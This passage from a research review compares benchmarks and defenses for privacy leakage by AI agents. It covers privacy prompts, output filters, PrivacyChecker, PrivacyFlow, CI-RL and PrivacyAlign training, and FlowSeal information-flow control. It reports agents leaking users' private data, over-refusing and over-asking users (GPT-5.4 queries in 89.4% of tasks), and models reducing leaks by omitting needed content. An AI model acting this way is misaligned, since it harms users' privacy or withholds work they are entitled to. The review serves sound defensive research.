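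Guo and colleagues tried to remove debatable cases before testing. A language model played three people: one who distrusts organizations with personal data, one who accepts disclosures that a task requires, and one who rarely worries about privacy. A detail stayed on the protected list only if all three objected to sharing it. The model also checked each case against the text of a privacy law, such as the EU's GDPR or HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A human annotator then reviewed 157 protected details from 50 tasks and agreed with 94.3% of the labels.

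These checks make the labels more credible than a single model's opinion, and they would probably have excluded the dry-cleaner in AgentCIBench. But GPT-5.4 generated the scenarios, played all three people and judged the leaks, so the whole test depends on how that one model treats privacy. Reviewing a label is also easier than choosing one from scratch, which may partly explain why agreement was much higher than in PrivacyAlign. Some of the remaining disagreement was about the kind of detail that leaked most. The annotator thought it was fine to tell hotel staff some of a guest's preferences so that they could offer better service.

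Goel and Gurevych report a kappa of 0.89 between their scorer and two annotators who hadn't seen its verdicts. Because each scenario specifies which items are off limits, the agreement mainly shows that the scorer can find those items in a message, not that people would agree those items should be off limits.

Staab and colleagues converted the 493 PrivacyLens cases to their own format and ran an agent on them with their PrivacyFlow defense. Their judge flagged 91 privacy failures, but on review they attributed only 47 to the agent. The rest were mistakes in the test cases, mistakes by the judge, or cases too ambiguous to call. Excluding these would cut the leakage rate from 18.5% to 9.5%. But they had an interest in finding such mistakes, and they describe rechecking only failures, which wouldn't reveal any leaks the judge had missed. The correction would also matter less for an agent that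 leaked more often, because genuine failures would make up more of the total.

### Comparing agents across benchmarks

Because the cases are hard, Goel and Gurevych ask readers to treat their rates as a ranking of agents, not as estimates of real-world risk. This is reasonable within one benchmark, where every agent faces the same scenarios. The gap between 32.5% and 94.4% in AgentCIScope is also much too wide for the judge's errors to explain, since the judge agreed with a human on 46 of 50 tasks. But rankings don't carry over well from one benchmark to another.

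| Model | PrivacyBench, per task | AgentCIBench | AgentCIScope, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% | Not tested | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 46.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% | 18.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 98.3% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked the least of the six agents on PrivacyBench but the most of the 12 on AgentCIScope. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on PrivacyBench but were almost 80 points apart on AgentCIBench. GPT-5.4's refusals explain only part of that gap, since its leakage rate was only 32.4% even when it didn't refuse.

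One possible reason is that Gemini models wrote the PrivacyBench scenarios and judged the results, which could favour Gemini agents. Staab and colleagues checked outputs by hand but acknowledge that some bias may remain. Another possible reason is that Gemini agents may respond more strongly to instructions that push for completeness, which are common in AgentCIScope. The published results aren't enough to separate these explanations. Until someone runs the same agents on the same tasks with and without the push for completeness, a low rank on one benchmark is weak evidence that an agent would leak private information from someone's ordinary mail.

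## What reduces leakage, and at what cost?

The easiest remedy is a privacy prompt, but its measured effect ranges from no reduction in leakage to a cut of more than two-thirds. The remedies that take more work are filtering the agent's text, making the agent check each disclosure, retraining the model, and using ordinary software to block messages.

### Privacy prompts

Goel and Gurevych tried three prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first told the agent to read only the fields the task required and leave out neighbouring rows. The second gave it four criteria, including whether an item was necessary and whether it suited the recipient. The third made the agent name the recipient and the norms that apply to that person before writing anything.

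Average engaged leakage (the rate among tasks the agent didn't refuse) fell from 51.7% to 16.2% with the third prompt, and to 15.8% and 19.0% with the other two. The 51.7% baseline is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the same three models average 43.8%. But raw leakage also fell, from 37.7% to between 12.5% and 15.4%, so the improvement doesn't depend on that baseline.

The third prompt also raised average utility from 63.2% to 86.3%. GPT-5.4 probably accounts for part of the increase. It had refused many of the scenarios, and instructions for choosing what to share may have given it an alternative. Even if the other two models had reached 100%, GPT-5.4's utility would have had to rise by at least 14 points to produce that average.

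On PrivacyBench, Staab and colleagues found that a basic instruction to preserve the user's privacy hardly helped. The share of tasks without a leak rose from 68.1% to 70.7% for Kimi K2, stayed at 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fell from 89.5% to 86.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sonnet's average utility dropped from 0.846 to 0.759 even though it leaked in just as many tasks. Results also varied on the older benchmarks, where the PrivacyLens prompt changed little but the AgentDAM prompt cut GPT-4o's leakage by three-quarters.

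### Why prompts help unevenly

The successful prompts most likely worked because they told the agent how to decide what to share, rather than only telling it to be careful. This is an inference, because the four benchmarks differ in their models and cases as well as their prompts. The PrivacyLens prompt asked for "the highest level of discretion and security" and left the model to work out what that required. AgentDAM's prompt listed types of sensitive detail and included a worked example, and Goel and Gurevych's made the agent write down who would read the message.

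Tests that change only the prompt support this explanation. Wang and Zhang compared four prompts on their paired stories about sharing photographs.

| Prompt | Mistral Large 3: leaked photo | Mistral Large 3: shared when appropriate | Qwen3-VL-8B: leaked photo | Qwen3-VL-8B: shared when appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 97.3% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| Ask whether sharing fits the norms | 29.6% | 92.0% | 13.1% | 90.4% |
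| Inspect the image with a checklist | 62.9% | 90.4% | 76.3% | 90.2% |
| Use a set format for refusals | 63.5% | 93.3% | 54.8% | 86.4% |
| Reason step by step | 8.6% | 13.4% | 69.1% | 91.0% |

Only asking about norms greatly reduced leaks in both models without much loss of utility. Step-by-step reasoning made Mistral refuse most of the appropriate requests too, and it did little for Qwen. So extra reasoning isn't enough unless the prompt directs it at the right question.

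The judgment that a task demands probably matters as well, and a general reminder about privacy doesn't help an agent make that judgment. In AgentDAM, an agent can protect the planted facts by leaving out whatever the task doesn't need. In PrivacyLens, it has to notice that a fact may be relevant to the task but inappropriate to share with this recipient. PrivacyBench requires the same judgment across several applications, sometimes when the sensitive fact is inside an email that the agent must forward.

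Prompts may be least effective at protecting a secret that no single source contains. Qiao and colleagues tested three prompts on such cases, scoring task completion and non-disclosure together out of 100. The prompts raised the score by only about 3.4 points on average.

The effect of a privacy prompt also depends on the model. In *PrivacyAlign*'s tests, the prompt reduced leaks in all six frontier models. GPT-5.5's leak rate, for example, fell from 23.3% to 14.5%. But the rate for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, stayed at 63%. The prompt also had a drawback for some of the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked less but left out needed information in 16.5% of its responses, up from 10.8%.

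### Filters

Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried two filters on AgentDAM. The input filter used GPT-4o to strip unneeded details from the user's data before the agent saw it, and the output filter checked the agent's output for leaks. They call the results unsatisfactory, but for the GPT-4o agent, leakage fell from 36.2% to 14.2% with the input filter and 14.6% with the output filter. The privacy prompt reduced it further, to 8.5%, but its advantage over the filters came almost entirely from the Reddit tasks. On the other two sites combined, the agent leaked in 12 tasks with the prompt, 12 with the output filter and 15 with the input filter. Both filters lowered task completion by three or four points, about as much as the prompt did.

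A filter reduced utility far more on AgentCIBench. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model, Qwen-3.6-35B, edit each draft before it was sent. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but utility fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter removed one to two items per message, including required ones. The filter leaked slightly less than their prompts did, which contradicts their claim that the prompts strictly dominate it on both measures, though few users would accept the loss of utility.

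The filter removed too much because it wasn't given the task. Suppose a draft includes the line "Physio, Thursday at 4". The line belongs in the message if the user asked the agent to send their partner the week's appointments, but it is a leak in a status update for a colleague. Without the user's request, a filter can only go by how private the line looks, so a strict filter will delete it from both messages.

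The scoring probably explains some of the difference between the benchmarks. On AgentDAM, a post with the right title can pass even if it has lost useful sentences, but AgentCIBench requires the message to include every needed item.

### Checking each disclosure

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes PrivacyChecker, which makes the agent apply contextual integrity explicitly. The paper first reruns PrivacyLens with its original privacy prompt. GPT-4o answered 98.0% of the probing questions correctly but leaked in 33.1% of cases, and its reasoning before those leaks rarely mentioned privacy.

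In its basic form, PrivacyChecker is a single, more demanding prompt with three steps:

1. The agent lists every information flow that the request and the retrieved data imply, with all five parameters of contextual integrity. For John's weekly report, one flow would take his talks with other employers from his private calendar to his manager.
2. It answers yes or no to whether each flow is appropriate, with a short reason. The flow about John's job search should get a no.
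3. It writes the message, using the approved flows and leaving out or generalizing the rest.

On the same 493 cases, GPT-4o's leakage fell from 33.1% to 8.3%, while its helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. Among helpful actions alone, leakage fell from 33.6% to 9.2%. This is the clearest evidence that the weak result in PrivacyLens came largely from the wording of its prompt. Of the eight models in the main results, only DeepSeek-R1 showed the reduction of over 75% that Wang and colleagues claim "across diverse LLMs", although GPT-4o came very close at 74.8%. Leakage for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B fell only from 39.8% to 24.2%.

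Leakage rose when the models had to judge the flows without writing down their verdicts, from 15.9% to 30.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 8.3% to 11.4% for GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o the correct flows instead of making it find them cut its leakage from 8.3% to 4.3%.

The check can still fail at any step. Of DeepSeek-R1's 36 remaining leaks, the model misjudged the flow in 18 and missed it in three. In 11 others, it wrote a correct judgment and then disclosed the information anyway in the message a few lines later. Wang and colleagues attribute the last four mainly to the evaluator.

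PrivacyLens-Live tests PrivacyChecker on working tools. Wang and colleagues loaded the data from 150 PrivacyLens cases into real Gmail and Notion accounts and let an agent running on OpenAI's o3 search them itself. Without PrivacyChecker, the agent leaked in 26.3% of cases, compared with 17.4% when it started from a finished trajectory. Their case studies suggest that messy searches partly explain the increase, because an agent sometimes found the confidential document but not the public one it should have used.

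PrivacyChecker cut live leakage to between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on where it was installed. Leakage was lowest when it ran as a separate tool that had to approve each email, but the difference between the lowest and highest rates is about five cases. In 36 new cases involving three applications and a second agent that made the request, leakage fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%. With more to keep track of, the agents often missed or misread an information flow.

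### Planning the whole task

PrivacyFlow, the defense by Staab and colleagues, makes the privacy decision before the agent acts. An initial triage rates how sensitive the requested data is. A planner then lists each piece of information the task would use, its source and what each recipient already knows. Next, the system simulates what the recipients could infer. In one pilot case, an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review.

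A checker compares the planned flows with the norms of their original contexts. A judge then approves the plan, blocks it, sends it back for revision or asks the user. If the judge approves, a separate agent carries out the plan.

This raised the share of task sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points. The table also shows a stricter measure, the share of sequences in which the agent leaked nothing and fully completed every task.

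| Model | No leak: before | No leak: after | No leak and all tasks complete: before | No leak and all tasks complete: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 21.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 32.9% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 12.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 7.7% | 15.4% |

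On the stricter measure, the gains were much smaller, and GPT-5.4 did worse. Much of this loss may be avoidable. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow fixed 382 leaks and introduced 57, but it caused 240 new task failures. Only 26 of those were on tasks where it had fixed a leak. Most of the others happened where there was no leak to prevent, because the plan omitted something the task needed.

An assistant that asks its user about nearly every task leaves most of the work of protecting privacy to that user. GPT-5.4 asked a question in 89.4% of tasks, compared with 25.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Staab and colleagues counted approved disclosures as acceptable, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences that passed on privacy with average utility of at least 0.5 rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. The user in these tests was a language model that accepted most plans, so the results don't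 show how well real people would answer.

PrivacyFlow is also slow. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens. It does not force the final agent to follow the approved plan, either.

### Training the model

Training could make an agent more careful without a long prompt or extra steps. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) developed CI-RL, which uses reinforcement learning. Each training case lists strings the answer should include and strings it should leave out. The model earns reward for including the first kind and loses reward for including the second.

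PrivacyAlign argues that matching strings is a poor substitute for following norms. A model can paraphrase a secret without triggering the penalty, and it loses reward if it paraphrases something it should share. The lists of allowed and forbidden text, which GPT-4 wrote, are also unreliable. In 37 of 729 cases, the same text earns both reward and penalty. In one hotel booking case, for instance, "250 attendees" is on both lists.

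PrivacyAlign replaces the lists with human judgments. For each of 1,150 training scenarios, at least two people compared two sample responses, marked what each one leaked or left out, and explained their preference. During training, the model writes four new responses to each scenario. A frozen copy of the original model uses these annotations to score every pair of new responses from −2 to +2, according to which is better. A response's reward is its average score against the other three, and training favours responses whose reward is above the group's average. A penalty for very short answers stops the model from protecting privacy by writing almost nothing.

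The main measure is the clean rate, the share of responses that neither leak anything nor omit something important.

| Model | Untrained | CI-RL | PrivacyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 32.6% |

For Nemotron, leaks fell from 56.1% to 28.6% and omissions barely changed. CI-RL cut Nemotron's leaks to 38.3% but raised omissions from 53.4% to 61.5%, so some of that reduction came from saying less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because each method used its own training data. The judges that scored the results also read human annotations, which may favour a model trained on the same kind of feedback.

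The best of the trained models still failed in two-thirds of cases, while GPT-5.5 had a clean rate of 63.2% without this training. The improvement carried over unevenly to PrivacyLens, where Nemotron's leakage fell by 11 points but the two Qwen models improved by only about two.

Training may work better for the inferred secrets that prompts did little to protect. Qiao and colleagues trained a model on examples of safe answers and on preferences between answers. On a separate test set, its combined score rose by 16.2 points, compared with an average of 5.0 for prompts.

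Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Collapse* that benign fine-tuning can break contextual privacy in language models. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat any leakage tests afterwards, even if its training data looks harmless.

### Enforcement outside the model

All the remedies so far rely on a model to make the right choice each time. Another approach is to limit what the agent can read or send. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) designed AirGapAgent to give a conversational agent only the data its task requires before it talks to anyone else. An agent can't disclose a record it never received, however badly it reasons later. But a language model selects the data, so a mistake at that stage can still expose a secret or withhold something the task needs. The method also fits PrivacyBench-style tasks poorly, since the agent has to search mail and notes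 to find out what it needs.

Information-flow control lets the agent read private data but restricts where the data can go. Software labels each piece of data and copies the label to anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied this to agents in FIDES, which uses labels for confidentiality and for integrity (how trustworthy the data is).

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which adds a checkpoint that intercepts everything an agent tries to write or share. A summary of two protected records needs permission for both. The checkpoint lets content c go to destination d if the destination's clearance is at least as high as the content's label, written ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d), or if a separate checker finds that the content reveals nothing from a protected record. Otherwise, the software blocks the message, and the agent can ask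 the data's owner for permission.

Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unauthorized recipient through this checkpoint only if the checker makes a mistake. The guarantee covers the software, but the checker is itself a language model and can make mistakes. Its job is much narrower than the agent's, since it sees only the protected records and the proposed output.

In tests where recipients deliberately tried to obtain private records, FlowSeal kept leakage to at most 3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses. These tests don't measure ordinary oversharing, although FlowSeal's checkpoint works the same way whatever the recipient intends.

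The guarantee also depends on the labels. A person or an automated process has to register each sensitive record and who may receive it. Shim and colleagues point out that email headers, document permissions and contact lists already contain ownership information, but this doesn't specify who else may see a record. John's calendar shows that the lunch with the recruiter is his, but it doesn't show that his manager shouldn't hear about it. If John lists his manager as trusted, FlowSeal lets through every message to the manager. If John doesn't, FlowSeal should hold anything that draws on a protected record, including the parts of his weekly report that his manager needs, until John approves it.
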